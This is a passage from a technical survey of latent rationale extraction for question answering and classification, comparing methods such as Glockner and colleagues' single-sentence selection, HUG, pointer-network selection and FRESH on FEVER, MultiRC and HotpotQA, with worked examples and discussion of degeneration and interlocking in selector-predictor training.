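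Even the label-only version depended a little on gold rationales, because Paranjape and colleagues chose its settings, including $\pi$, by checking agreement with gold rationales on validation data. Someone without gold rationales would have to guess $\pi$ or tune it on answers alone.

The model's errors suggest what it learned from the labels. One FEVER claim is that unforced labour is a reason for human trafficking. The model judged this supported, although the article gives forced labour as a purpose of trafficking. It had apparently found the right part of the article and matched the words without accounting for the "un-".

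### Letting every sentence answer alone

Glockner and colleagues removed the random draws by limiting a rationale to one sentence. A text of $n$ sentences then has only $n$ possible rationales, so the model can try them all. It answers the question separately with each sentence, and once with no sentence in case the question can be answered without the text.

The same network does the selecting and the answering. For each pairing it produces a raw score, called a logit, for every possible answer. The largest logit becomes the confidence $c_i$ of that pairing. A softmax turns the confidences into weights, and the weights multiply the errors:

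$$w_i = \frac{e^{c_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{c_j/\tau}}, \qquad \text{loss} = \sum_i w_i\, \ell_i,$$

where $\ell_i$ is the error of the answer from pairing $i$. In the terms of the formula for $p(y \mid x)$, the weights play the part of $p(z \mid x)$, and the model computes the average error exactly because so few selections remain.

One of FEVER's claims is that Joan Crawford had four marriages. Suppose the model assigns the following logits to a sentence saying that she married four times, to a sentence about her withdrawal from public life, and to the empty pairing. (The logits are invented.)

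| Paired with the claim | Logit for "supported" | Logit for "refuted" | Confidence | Weight at τ = 1 | Error if "supported" is correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| She married four times | 3 | −1 | 3 | 0.844 | 0.02 |
| She withdrew from public life | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.114 | 1.31 |
| No sentence | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.042 | 0.69 |

The weights are $e^3 = 20.09$, $e^1 = 2.72$ and $e^0 = 1$, each divided by their sum, 23.80. The weighted loss is 0.19. The second sentence gives the wrong answer, but its low weight keeps its contribution to the loss small. If "refuted" had been the correct label, the error of the first sentence would be 4.02 and the weighted loss 3.46. The model could then reduce the loss by lowering its confidence in that sentence or by changing the answer it draws from it.

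The softmax is needed to make the weights add up to one. If the model multiplied errors by raw confidences, it could drive the loss towards minus infinity by making every confidence very negative, without learning to answer anything. A higher temperature spreads the weight more evenly. At $\tau = 2$, the weights in the example would be 0.63, 0.23 and 0.14, so the model would settle on one sentence more slowly.

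At test time the model returns the sentence with the highest confidence and the answer it gave from that sentence. Glockner and colleagues also trained a version with gold rationales, using a separate objective to raise the confidence for gold sentences and lower it for the rest. They ran each model with three random seeds, which set its random starting state. The figures after ± are standard deviations.

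| Model | FEVER answer F1 | FEVER rationale F1 | MultiRC answer F1 | MultiRC rationale F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full text | 90.2 ± 0.4 | – | 67.3 ± 1.3 | – |
| One sentence, answer labels only | 90.1 ± 0.8 | 79.7 ± 4.3 | 65.2 ± 3.5 | 21.4 ± 15.1 |
| One sentence, with gold rationales | 90.7 ± 0.7 | 91.9 ± 0.1 | 67.4 ± 0.4 | 46.1 ± 0.6 |

On FEVER, the label-only model answered as well as one that read the whole article, and it usually found a gold sentence. The best model trained with gold rationales and the best trained without them gave the same answer to 93.8% of claims, and in 86% of those cases they chose the same sentence. This suggests that answer labels provide most of the information a selector needs on this dataset. Selection is easier on FEVER because nearly all claims need only one sentence of evidence (96,702 of 97,957 in the training data), which also makes it barely a multi-hop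 task.

On MultiRC, a multi-hop task, the three runs differed sharply in ways the average doesn't show. In two runs, about half of the selected sentences belonged to the gold rationale (53.1% and 50.7%), but in the third, none did. The third run still scored 60.9 on answers, compared with 69.4 and 65.5 for the other two and 36.3 for always giving the most common label. Glockner and colleagues attribute the failure to an unlucky starting point that let the model settle on arbitrary features. Choosing the run with the best answer score would have avoided it, but this is a weak safeguard when the scores are so close.

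Gold rationales removed nearly all of this variation but barely improved the best achievable answer score. This fits Glockner and colleagues' further finding that many MultiRC questions have single-sentence shortcuts.

The label-only method failed on film reviews. It scored 53.3 on answers, compared with 90.1 for a model that read the full review and 85.6 for the version with gold rationales. One reason is that the dataset has only 1,600 training reviews, and they are long. The main reason is that reviews usually mix praise and criticism. One negative review praises two actors, a subplot and a supporting performance before concluding that the film fails. The method predicts the overall verdict from each sentence separately, so in training the model has to learn either to label clear praise as negative or to give it low confidence. Both make it worse at recognising positive reviews. On validation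 data, the models recognised 93% of negative reviews but only 32% of positive ones. They classified one favourable review of *Primary Colors* as negative because of a closing sentence containing the word "scary".

A FEVER article contains evidence either for a claim or against it, but not both. The model can give an irrelevant sentence low confidence without learning anything false.

### Comparing the methods

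ERASER's token F1 allows a direct comparison of all three label-only methods, but only a rough one, because three teams trained the models differently.

| Method | FEVER answer | FEVER overlap | MultiRC answer | MultiRC overlap | Film reviews answer | Film reviews overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lei and colleagues' method, as rebuilt for ERASER | 71.8 | 0.0 | 64.8 | 0.0 | 92.0 | 32.2 |
| Paranjape and colleagues | 84.7 | 42.7 | 62.1 | 24.9 | 84.0 | 27.5 |
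| Glockner and colleagues, one sentence | 90.1 | 73.7 | 65.2 | 20.9 | 53.3 | 7.8 |

The methods' ranking on FEVER reverses on film reviews, mostly because of the assumptions behind each method. Lei and colleagues assume only that a rationale is short and comes in phrases. Their selector can therefore gather praise and blame from all over a review, but it has to search an enormous number of word combinations with only noisy feedback. Paranjape and colleagues assume that every text has about the same share of evidence. This works tolerably everywhere but never perfectly, since the model returns a fifth of the article even when one sentence settles a claim. Glockner and colleagues assume that one sentence is enough and that the text doesn't contradict itself, both of which hold for FEVER but not for film reviews.

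The 2020 papers use BERT, a pretrained language model from 2018. Its common version has about 110 million parameters, which is very small by present standards, so the papers' absolute scores are a poor guide to what label-only training could achieve today. The assumptions remain more relevant because they concern how the evidence is structured, which doesn't depend on the model's strength.

Recent work, such as *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training* (2025), still builds on Lei and colleagues' pairing of a selector with a predictor. Researchers also still assume that a few passages are decisive, and now apply this assumption to much longer texts. *MIL-BERT* (Cadigan, Freitag and Yeh, 2026) classifies texts of up to nearly a million tokens (words or pieces of words) by cutting them into short overlapping excerpts. It first scores every excerpt without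 storing the data needed to compute gradients. It then trains only on the top-scoring excerpts, so memory use depends on the number of excerpts kept, not the length of the text.

One of their tasks is to decide which content warnings a story needs. The method suits this task unusually well because one violent passage is enough to justify a violence warning. Trained only on labels for whole stories, the model judged individual passages with an average accuracy of 70.9%, not far below the 74.7% of Mixtral 8x7B, a much larger language model. On European legal acts, with more than four thousand possible labels, it scored 69.2, while an ordinary BERT classifier scored 73.1.

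Answer labels can also improve the evidence that a language model cites when nothing restricts what it reads. In *Verdicts Without Annotated Evidence*, Nayakanti, Gupta and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 9 billion parameters to judge whether a contract supports a statement, contradicts it or doesn't mention it. Training on the verdicts alone raised accuracy from 74.7% to 89.6%. When the researchers then asked the model to quote its evidence as well, its quotations matched the passages marked by human annotators with an F1 of 56.4, up from 49.3 before training.

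They attribute the improvement to better verdicts, because a model that wrongly decides a contract doesn't mention something will quote nothing. But on the cases that counted towards the evidence score, the trained model quoted evidence slightly less often than before (93.4% of cases against 96.5%) and its quotations were more often correct, so its choice of passages seems to have improved too. The result comes from one training run on one collection of contracts. The model also reads the whole contract before it answers, so its verdict need not depend on the passages it quotes, whereas the verdict in Glockner and colleagues' method does depend on the selected sentence.

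### Sentences that help only together

These assumptions are even less likely to hold for multi-hop questions. If each sentence has to answer the concert hall question alone, neither Maren sentence is enough, while the Renn sentence mentions both the architect and Bergen. A method that selects only one sentence will therefore tend by design to choose the Renn sentence, even without bias in the training data.

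Independent draws at least allow the Maren pair to be selected together. But if each sentence starts with a probability of 0.25, both appear in only one draw out of sixteen, and in the other fifteen neither gets credit for what they can do jointly. Independence causes a different problem when either of two sentences would be enough. In the Crawford article, two sentences would each support the claim about her marriages, so the ideal selector would choose only one. If each is drawn independently with a probability of one half, both are selected a quarter of the time and neither is selected another quarter.

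## How can a latent rationale span several sentences and documents?

The rationale for a bridge question usually lies in two documents, and a selector can often recognise the second only by using the first. Zhao and colleagues' question about Copsi and the two rivers does not mention York. The York paragraph is relevant only because, in the paragraph on Copsi, William the Conqueror sends Copsi back to York.

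A selector that scores each paragraph against the question alone can't use the Copsi paragraph when it scores the York paragraph. If someone edited the Copsi paragraph so that William sent Copsi to Lincoln, the York paragraph would become a distractor but keep the same score. Such a selector has to rely on surface clues, like the word "confluence" in the York paragraph or "Two Rivers" in the name of a publisher. A pretrained network might remember where Copsi lived, but that won't help with obscure people. Comparison questions don't have this problem because they name both subjects.

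### Earlier routes

Chen, Lin and Durrett (2019), in *Multi-hop Question Answering via Reasoning Chains*, trained a model to select sentences in order, so that each choice could depend on the one before. They had no annotated chains, so they built approximate ones automatically. Their program linked two sentences if they named the same person, place or thing, or came from the same paragraph. It then searched for every path from the question to a sentence containing the answer. The training target was either the shortest path or the one that shared the most words with the question.

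One question asks what government position was held by the woman who played Corliss Archer in the film *Kiss and Tell*. A good path goes from the film to its star, Shirley Temple, and then to a sentence about her time as Chief of Protocol of the United States. The search also finds a path through the film's sequel, in which Temple also starred. This path is weaker because the reader has to infer that she played the same part in the original.

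These labels are easy to produce but crude. The shortest paths averaged 1.6 sentences, so many of them must have had only one sentence, which mentions something in the question and also contains the answer. Sentences like the Renn sentence in the concert hall example therefore serve as training labels. The paths chosen for word overlap averaged 1.9 sentences and matched the gold rationales with an F1 of 63.9.

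At test time, the model keeps its five best chains and passes up to five of their sentences to a separate answer model. This gave an answer F1 of 70.3 on HotpotQA, against 75.4 with the gold sentences. Selecting sentences in order instead of independently raised answer F1 from 68.3 to 69.7, while overlap with gold rationales rose only from 63.4 to 63.7. Chen and colleagues also asked crowd workers to answer 50 questions from the selected sentences alone. The workers were "quite confident" on 37 questions with the model's chains and on 33 with the gold sentences, so people could use the chains about as well as the gold sentences.

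*Learning to Recover Reasoning Chains for Multi-Hop Question Answering via Cooperative Games* (Feng, Yu and colleagues, 2020) uses two cooperating models to recover a reasoning chain. One selects passages and the other connects them.

The untrained formula of Yadav and colleagues scores whole sets of sentences. For a set $P$, the score is

$$S(P) = \frac{R}{1 + O}\,(1 + C_A)\,(1 + C_Q),$$

where $R$ is the average relevance of the sentences according to BM25, a standard keyword-search formula, and $O$ is the word overlap between them. $C_A$ and $C_Q$ measure how fully the set covers the words of a candidate answer and of the question, with more weight on rare words. On MultiRC the chosen sets matched the gold rationales with an F1 of 56.4, against 51.0 for the same number of sentences ranked by BM25 alone. A supervised selector trained on all of MultiRC's domains did better, at 60.9. But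 one trained only on fiction scored anywhere from 45.2 to 63.1 depending on the domain. Its lowest score was on science textbooks, where the formula scored 54.6.

The formula requires a candidate answer, like those in a multiple-choice question, but the Copsi question doesn't come with one. The formula also has no term for the connection between sentences. The two Maren sentences lose points for sharing the word "Maren", even though that word links them.

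In *Select, Answer and Explain*, Tu, Huang and colleagues (2020) trained their system, SAE, on gold rationales throughout. SAE first picks two of the ten paragraphs supplied with each HotpotQA question. When it scored each paragraph separately, it found both gold paragraphs for 70.7% of questions. Adding a layer that lets the paragraphs' representations influence one another raised this to 87.1%, so separate scoring makes selection less accurate even with gold labels. SAE then reads both paragraphs in full and outputs an answer and a set of supporting sentences in parallel. *Bactrainus* (2025) describes a supervised pipeline in which an 8-billion-parameter language model answers from predicted supporting sentences.

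### Hop, Union, Generate

Zhao and colleagues' model, called HUG after the paper's title, learns from answers alone but assigns probabilities to whole sets. Here $x$ is the question, $d$ a set of documents, $z_i$ the sentences selected from document $d_i$, $z$ all the selected sentences together, and $y$ the answer:

$$p(d, z, y \mid x) = p(d \mid x)\, \prod_i p(z_i \mid d_i, x)\; p(y \mid z, x).$$

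The three factors match the three words of the name. "Hop" selects the documents, "Union" selects sentences within each document and pools them, and "Generate" produces the answer.

HotpotQA's ten paragraphs form 45 pairs. An encoder reads each paragraph together with the question and turns it into a vector $e_i$. A small neural network then scores each pair from the two vectors and the size of their difference:

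$$f(d, x) = \mathrm{MLP}\big([\,e_1,\; e_2,\; |e_1 - e_2|\,]\big).$$

A softmax over all 45 scores gives the probabilities. This takes ten runs of the encoder instead of 45, but the encoder never reads two paragraphs together. The small network can therefore match the two paragraphs only if the Copsi vector retains that he went to York and the York vector retains that its paragraph is about York. The model scores each pair as a unit, although the name "Hop" suggests that it reads one document and then looks for the next.

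Within a paragraph, the encoder produces a vector $s_j$ for each sentence. HUG averages the vectors of a candidate set and multiplies the average by a learned vector $v$:

$$g(z_i, x) = v^{\top}\Big(\frac{1}{|z_i|}\sum_{j \in z_i} s_j\Big) = \frac{1}{|z_i|}\sum_{j \in z_i} v^{\top} s_j.$$

The right-hand side, a rearrangement of the published formula, scores a set as the average of its sentences' individual scores. An average can't exceed the highest score in it, so barring ties, the most probable set in each paragraph is a single sentence. Either HUG returns one sentence per paragraph or the implementation departs from the formula. The sentence vectors reflect the surrounding text, but the formula gives no bonus to sentences that are useful only together.

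The selected sentences and the question then go to BART, a pretrained model that generates text, which writes the answer.

Training should maximise the probability of the correct answer summed over every selection. If each paragraph had four sentences, there would be 15 non-empty selections per paragraph, 225 per pair and 10,125 per question, each needing its own run of BART. HUG keeps only the ten most probable pairs and the nine most probable selections within each:

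$$\mathcal{L} \approx \log \sum_{d \,\in\, \text{top }10}\;\; \sum_{z \,\in\, \text{top }9 \text{ for } d} p(y, z, d \mid x).$$

That leaves 90 runs. The invented numbers below illustrate what the model learns from the sum about the Copsi question, with one selection per pair for simplicity.

| Pair of paragraphs | Selector's probability | Generator's probability of the correct rivers | Share of the total | Push on the pair's score |
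|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copsi and York | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.508 | +0.308 |
| Copsi and Two Rivers Press | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.016 | −0.484 |
| York and Two Rivers Press | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.476 | +0.176 |

The correct pair gains the most, but the pair without the Copsi paragraph gains too. The York paragraph mentions only one meeting of rivers, so the generator can guess the answer without information about where Copsi lived. Training favors the Copsi paragraph only because it raises the generator's probability from 0.5 to 0.8. If the generator could answer equally well without that paragraph, the label would not train the selector to include it.

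The approximation can also lower the probability of the correct pair. A pair outside the top ten has no share of the total, so its push, zero minus its current probability, is always negative. If the correct pair starts outside the top ten, only what the model learns from other questions can raise it into the top ten.

At test time, HUG takes the most probable pair, then the most probable sentences within that pair, and runs BART once on those sentences.

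Several assumptions limit what HUG can select:

- For HotpotQA, a rationale comes from exactly two documents.
- Once HUG has chosen the documents, it selects sentences in each independently. If the first document determined which of several sentences in the second was relevant, the selector could not use that.
- A rationale has at most four sentences on HotpotQA and three on the other datasets. The Beecham rationale, with four, just fits.
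- On FEVER, the selected sentences must be next to one another.

The team decided when to stop training HUG without gold rationales, by keeping the version with the best answer F1 on validation data. For the small model, this version had a sentence F1 of 67.1. Choosing by exact answer matches gave the same score, and choosing by the probability of the answer gave 65.8.

### How well HUG selects

The table compares sentence F1 and answer F1. The retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) baseline also learns from answers alone, but Zhao and colleagues adapted it to score sentences one at a time and return the top three.

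| Model | HotpotQA sentences | HotpotQA answers | MuSiQue sentences | MuSiQue answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 40.5 | – | 12.9 | – |
| RAG, 221 million parameters | 49.0 | 62.8 | 32.0 | 24.2 |
| Chen and colleagues, one chain | 64.5 | 66.0 | – | – |
| HUG, 221 million parameters | 67.1 | 66.8 | 34.2 | 25.1 |
| HUG, 761 million parameters | 72.5 | 73.5 | 44.4 | 39.1 |
| SAE, trained on gold rationales | 87.4 | 80.8 | 75.2 | 52.3 |

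At equal size, HUG beats RAG by 18 points on HotpotQA sentences but by only 4 on answers. The table understates the performance of Chen and colleagues' method because it uses their result for a single chain. With five chains and a stronger pretrained model, they reported an answer F1 of 74.1 on HotpotQA's test set, slightly above the larger HUG's score.

SAE's lead shows how much information gold rationales still add, especially on MuSiQue, where SAE is 31 points ahead on sentences. Part of its lead on answers may come from reading both paragraphs in full. The MuSiQue sentence scores also call for caution because the dataset marks support by paragraph, and Zhao and colleagues do not explain how they obtained sentence labels.

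To test whether joint document selection matters, the team trained a version that scores each document independently.

| Question type | Document selection | Sentence F1 | Document F1 | Answer F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge | Independent | 55.2 | 68.6 | 71.6 |
| Bridge | Joint | 71.0 | 87.3 | 75.7 |
| Comparison | Independent | 78.9 | 92.9 | 64.8 |
| Comparison | Joint | 78.1 | 91.1 | 69.7 |

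Each question has two documents to find and the model selects two, so a document F1 of 68.6 means the independent version found 1.37 of them on average, compared with 1.75 for the joint version. On comparison questions, the independent version did slightly better. One would expect this pattern if the difficulty lies in recognising the second document without the first.

On bridge questions, independent selection lowered sentence F1 by 15.8 points but answer F1 by only 4.1. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the independent version often reaches its answers by wrong reasoning. That seems likely, since a model can guess an answer from the document that contains it. However, the independent version was also trained differently, summing over the top five document sets and five selections in each instead of ten and nine. On comparison questions, it selected slightly better evidence but its answers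 scored 4.9 points lower, so something besides document selection must affect the answers.

HUG takes much longer to train than Glockner and colleagues' method. On MultiRC, with 80 candidate rationales per example, training took 11,544 seconds (about 3.2 hours) compared with 444 seconds, or 26 times as long. At test time HUG took ten times as long, 39 seconds compared with 3.9. The choice of answer model also affects how well the selector learns on MultiRC.

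### Selecting one sentence after another

Han, Jang and Kim (2025), in *Explainable Multi-Hop Question Answering*, returned to ordered selection but dropped the heuristic labels. Their model has a pointer network, a component that selects items from its input one at a time. At step $n$ it holds a state $h_n$ and compares it with the vectors $S$ of all the sentences:

$$\alpha_n = \mathrm{softmax}(h_n W_a S^{\top}), \qquad C_n = \sum_k \alpha_{n,k} S_k, \qquad \mathrm{input}_{n+1} = W_{in}[\,C_n ; h_n\,].$$

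The weights $\alpha_n$ show which sentences count most at that step. $C_n$ is the weighted average of the sentence vectors, and it feeds into the next state. If the first step puts most of its weight on the sentence about Copsi's return, the next state can contain information about "York", so the second step can put more weight on the York paragraph. The network thus handles through successive steps the dependence that HUG handles by scoring pairs.

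Training uses beam search, which keeps several promising sequences instead of only the best choice at each step. The model generates three paths of sentences and predicts an answer from each. If $y_r$ is the answer from path $r$, $y_D$ the model's answer from the full documents and $y_G$ the correct answer, the path's score is

$$f(r) = F_1(y_r, y_D) + F_1(y_r, y_G).$$

The model trains on the path with the highest score. Training raises the probabilities of the sentences on the path if the path's answer matches $y_D$ with an F1 above 0.5, and raises the probabilities of the other sentences if it doesn't. The same rule applies separately to $y_G$.

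In the concert hall example, the Renn sentence and the Maren pair both lead to Bergen and both receive the maximum score of 2, so this reward, like the other label-only methods, cannot distinguish between them. Its two comparisons can also conflict, because the first rewards fitting the model's own answer and the second rewards fitting the correct one. If the full documents lead the model to answer Oslo, a path that reproduces Oslo gains under the first comparison and loses under the second.

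On HotpotQA, the model scored a sentence F1 of 67.2 and an answer F1 of 60.2, averaged over three runs. Han and colleagues call its selections comparable to HUG's, but their table reports only the small version of HUG. The larger version scores 5 points higher on sentences and 13 points higher on answers. On MuSiQue, their model scored 35.4 on sentences and 25.0 on answers, again close to the small HUG.

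The pointer network selects a fixed number of sentences, three on HotpotQA, which favours recall (76.5%) over precision (60.1%). In one example, the question is when the park containing the concert hall Tivolis Koncertsal opened. One selected sentence places the hall in Tivoli Gardens, another gives the park's opening date, and the third, which describes who designed the hall and when, is unnecessary.

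The model is cheaper than HUG. Han and colleagues report 2.4 hours per pass through the training data against 5.8, and 150 examples per second against 65 at test time. (They list HUG at 340 million parameters, which matches neither version in Zhao and colleagues' paper, so the comparison is rough.)

Gold rationales support only the correct answer, so the team also had GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, score out of 100 how well the selected sentences supported the accompanying answer, right or wrong. It scored 1,000 examples from each dataset. In DocRED, the task is to identify the relation between two things named in a document, and IMDB consists of film reviews.

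| Source of the answer and sentences | HotpotQA | MuSiQue | DocRED | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Han and colleagues' model | 87.5 | 55.9 | 87.2 | 88.7 |
| GPT-4o mini | 92.4 | 81.0 | 51.0 | 95.4 |
| Dataset annotations | 95.5 | 82.6 | 65.0 | – |

Han and colleagues emphasise that the two models' averages are nearly equal, 79.8 and 79.9. The averages are close only because of DocRED, since GPT-4o mini is ahead on the other three datasets, including by 25 points on MuSiQue. The rater also gave human annotations only 65 on DocRED. The team compared the rater's scores with human ones and found a correlation of 0.81, but they used just 50 examples, all from DocRED, so the check provides little evidence about the ratings for multi-hop questions. In one row of the table, GPT-4o mini was also rating its own selections.

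The team's experiments with parts of the method removed are more informative.

| Version, on HotpotQA | Sentence F1 | Answer F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 67.2 | 60.2 |
| Without beam search | 61.1 | 60.8 |
| Without the reward for paths | 52.9 | 60.5 |
| Without either | 52.7 | 60.4 |
| Trained on gold rationales | 80.7 | 61.1 |

The reward improves sentence selection by about 14 points. Across these versions, sentence F1 varies by 28 points, while answer F1 varies by at most one. The answers can stay about as good when the selection changes because the model still searches the full documents for its answer.

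## Does answering only from selected sentences make the reasoning inspectable?

Han and colleagues' model consults the full documents when it answers, so the sentences it displays don't limit what the answer can depend on. A select-then-predict model is stricter, because its predictor is meant to receive only the question and the selected sentences. Researchers often call such models interpretable by design. A reader who sees the rationale might conclude any of four things from it:

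- The predictor received these sentences and no other text.
- Particular parts of these sentences mattered to the answer.
- The predictor combined them in a particular way.
- The selector chose them for a particular reason, such as that they support the answer.

The design shows only which text the predictor received, and only if no other text leaks in. In *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*, Jain, Pinter and colleagues (2020) acknowledge that they can guarantee which part of a document their predictor used, but not why their model selected that part or how the predictor used it.

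Suppose a predictor receives the two Maren sentences and answers Bergen. It may have identified the hall's architect and then found her home town. But Bergen is the only city in the two sentences, so a predictor that outputs whatever city it finds would give the same answer without using the sentence about the architect.

### A selector that gives the answer away

The selector reads the whole text, so its choice of sentences can tell the predictor something about the text the predictor can't read. Suppose a FEVER model has to decide whether an article supports a claim. The selector classifies the claim using the whole article, then passes on sentence 1 if the claim is true and sentence 2 if it is false. The predictor only has to learn which label goes with each sentence. If the selector is right 90% of the time, so is the system. A reader checking a claim about Joan Crawford's marriages would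 see the opening sentence of her article and the verdict "supported". The predictor did receive only that sentence, but the sentence doesn't show why the selector judged the claim to be true.

The predictor learns this code from ordinary training because the selector creates a correlation that does not exist in the articles. For example, suppose half of 1,000 claims are true. Every article has an opening sentence, so its presence does not indicate whether the claim is true. But if the selector passes that sentence on for 450 of the true claims and 50 of the false ones, the claim is true 90% of the time when the predictor receives an opening sentence.

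A choice between two sentences can signal only one of two answers, so signaling the answer this way is easiest with yes-or-no questions. When the answer could be any name, the selector can similarly convey an answer by forwarding a sentence that contains only one candidate.

Yu, Chang and colleagues (2019), in *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization*, call this problem degeneration, and they looked for it in Lei and colleagues' method. They trained the method to judge from short beer reviews whether the writer liked a beer's appearance. It tended to select colour words, such as "dark-brown/black color" from a review that also praised a "huge tan head" and "thick lacing". Most of these reviews open with the colour, so the selector could have used some colours to signal "positive" and others "negative". Accuracy was 76.4%, against 82.3% with the full text. These results suggest degeneration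 but don't prove it, since drinkers may prefer the look of some colours.

Zheng, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models*, show that a signal can look ordinary. In their construction, a hidden classifier reads a whole review and decides whether it is positive. The selector then picks the three words closest to a prepared list of positive or negative words, matching that decision. Readers would see "wonderful" beside a positive decision and find it reasonable. One could train a single network to imitate the hidden classifier and the selector together, and the resulting model would look like any other select-then-predict model.

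Jacovi and Goldberg tested whether a classifier could predict the model's decision from only the pattern of selected and unselected positions, without seeing any words.

| Source of the pattern | News topics | Film reviews | Electronics reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 25.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Lei and colleagues' method | 41.4% | 69.1% | 60.8% |
| FRESH (separately trained modules, described below) | 35.4% | 54.2% | 58.4% |

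The patterns carry information about the decisions, but as Jacovi and Goldberg point out, that doesn't prove that the predictors used it. There are also harmless explanations. If people who like a film tend to put their verdict at the end, a selector that just picks out the verdict will select the end of positive reviews more often. And the guessing baseline assumes that all classes are equally common, so a model that favours one class would look predictable for that reason alone.

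### Checking the text left behind

A selector that only signals has no need to include the evidence, so the evidence stays in the unselected text. Yu and colleagues' remedy is a second predictor that tries to answer from what the selector left out. The selector's training adds the penalty

$$\max\big(0,\; L_{\text{selected}} - L_{\text{rest}} + h\big),$$

where $L_{\text{selected}}$ is the error from the selected text, $L_{\text{rest}}$ is the error from the remainder, and $h$ is the gap the researchers want between them. Suppose $h = 0.4$. A signalling selector might have an error of 0.1 on the selected text and 0.2 on the remainder, for a penalty of 0.3. If it moved the evidence into the rationale, the second predictor could only guess, its error on a yes-or-no question would rise to about 0.69, and the penalty would vanish.

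The team also built a selector that receives the answer predicted from the full text as an extra input, to improve accuracy. They recognised that this could make signalling worse, since the selector then only has to encode an answer it already has. These results are for the short beer reviews, with rationales of about eight words.

| Selector | Accuracy from selected text | Accuracy from the rest |
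|---|---|---|
| Random | 74.3% | 83.1% |
| Lei and colleagues' method | 81.4% | 74.6% |
| The same, with the check | 82.9% | 73.2% |
| Selector given the answer | 87.0% | 85.8% |
| The same, with the check | 85.3% | 73.6% |

With the selector that was given the answer, the predictor matched a model given the full text (87.1%). But this selector left even more evidence in the unselected text than random selection did, so the few words it chose must have worked largely by signalling the answer. The check corrected most of this, but some evidence remained in the unselected text, since a classifier given that text scored above the 51.3% reached with no text.

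Zheng and colleagues object that the check can't rule out signalling. A selector can include all the evidence and still add a cue, such as including sentence 1 when the answer is "true" and sentence 2 when it is "false". The remaining sentences are then no use to the second predictor, while the main predictor answers from the cue instead of the evidence. The rationale looks much better than before, so the problem is harder to notice. The objection is right in principle, though the check does remove the incentive to leave evidence out.

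The check also changes what a rationale is supposed to contain, because it favours including every sentence that could lead a predictor to the answer, even by bad reasoning. In the concert hall example, suppose the selector correctly picks the two Maren sentences. The unselected sentences still include the one about Paul Renn, the critic from Bergen, so the second predictor can answer "Bergen" by matching words. Training then penalises the selector until it adds the Renn sentence to the rationale.

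Brinner and Zarrieß (2025), in *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization*, use the same idea without training a selector. Given a text and a trained classifier, they search for a mask that keeps the predicted class probable from the visible words alone and improbable from the hidden ones. Without a selector, there is no second module that could develop a code with the classifier. But the classifier made its prediction from the full text, so the mask explains the prediction without having restricted the text it was based on.

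### Training the modules separately

Jain and colleagues' approach, FRESH, prevents the selector and predictor from adapting to each other. It has three steps:

1. Train a model on full texts and answer labels.
2. Score how important each word was to that model, using its attention weights or gradients, and keep the highest-scoring words or the highest-scoring continuous stretch.
3. Train a new predictor that only ever receives the selected text.

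The importance scores need not be faithful to the model in step 1, because that model doesn't give the final answer. The guarantee of faithfulness applies to the new predictor, which sees only the selected sentences.

This procedure does not train the selector to improve the predictor's performance, so training cannot produce a code between the two. The selected words can still carry information about the answer, because the model in step 1 reads the whole text and forms a prediction, and the words it relies on may depend on that prediction. This would explain why Jacovi and Goldberg could partly predict FRESH's decisions from its patterns, though mostly less well than they could predict the decisions of Lei and colleagues' method.

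FRESH also answers well on MultiRC, scoring 0.67 with a fifth of each passage, compared with 0.68 for a model given the full text and at most 0.64 for Lei and colleagues' method. Jain and colleagues then asked crowd workers to judge the proposed answers to 100 MultiRC questions using only selected text.

| Text the workers saw | Correct judgements |
|---|---|
| Gold rationale | 87% |
| FRESH, continuous stretch | 69% |
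| Random continuous stretch | 65% |
| Lei and colleagues' method, continuous stretch | 57% |

FRESH's predictor did nearly as well with only the selected text as a model that read everything, but the selections helped people only slightly more than random ones. The predictor may have found evidence that people missed, but it seems more likely that it did not need much evidence, given how many MultiRC questions have shortcuts.

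### When selector and predictor lock each other in

Joint training can also go wrong without any code. In *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization* (2021), Yu and colleagues describe a text with two sentences, of which sentence 1 is more informative. By bad luck, the selector starts out choosing sentence 2, so the predictor learns to answer from sentence 2. If the selector now tries sentence 1, the predictor handles it badly because it has never seen such sentences. Training therefore pushes the selector back to sentence 2. The researchers call this interlocking, and illustrate it with these losses:

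| | Predictor used to sentence 1 | Predictor used to sentence 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Selector picks sentence 1 | 1 | 10 |
| Selector picks sentence 2 | 20 | 2 |

The best combination has a loss of 1. But from the combination with a loss of 2, changing only the selector raises the loss to 10, and changing only the predictor raises it to 20.

Gradual change doesn't help either. Let $\pi$ be the probability of selecting sentence 1, and let $\ell_1(\theta)$ and $\ell_2(\theta)$ be the losses of a predictor with parameters $\theta$ on each sentence. If the predictor always adapts as well as it can, the loss is

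$$L^*(\pi) = \min_\theta \big[\pi\, \ell_1(\theta) + (1-\pi)\, \ell_2(\theta)\big].$$

For any fixed predictor, the expression in brackets is a straight line in $\pi$. The minimum of many straight lines is a concave curve, which bulges upwards, so its low points are at the ends. With only the two predictors in the table, the loss is 2 at $\pi = 0$, rises to 7.33 at $\pi = 2/3$, and falls to 1 at $\pi = 1$. A selector that starts near $\pi = 0$ would have to increase the loss until $\pi = 2/3$ before it could reach the lower loss at $\pi = 1$.

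The team deliberately created the problem in beer reviews rated for aroma. The first sentence of a review usually describes the beer's appearance, and it contained the gold rationale in only 0.5% of test reviews. They put a comma or a full stop in front of this sentence, choosing the mark to match the rating 70%, 75% or 80% of the time. In every case, the true evidence predicted the rating better than the mark did.

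| Reliability of the mark | Reviews where the model selected the first sentence | Overlap with gold rationale (F1) | Answer accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 12.6% | 63.4 | 84.7% |
| 75% | 25.3% | 52.3 | 84.4% |
| 80% | 99.9% | 3.4 | 83.3% |

Overlap with the gold rationale fell by 60 points while accuracy fell by 1.4, so someone who checked only the answers would hardly have noticed that the model had switched from selecting evidence about aroma to selecting a punctuation mark.

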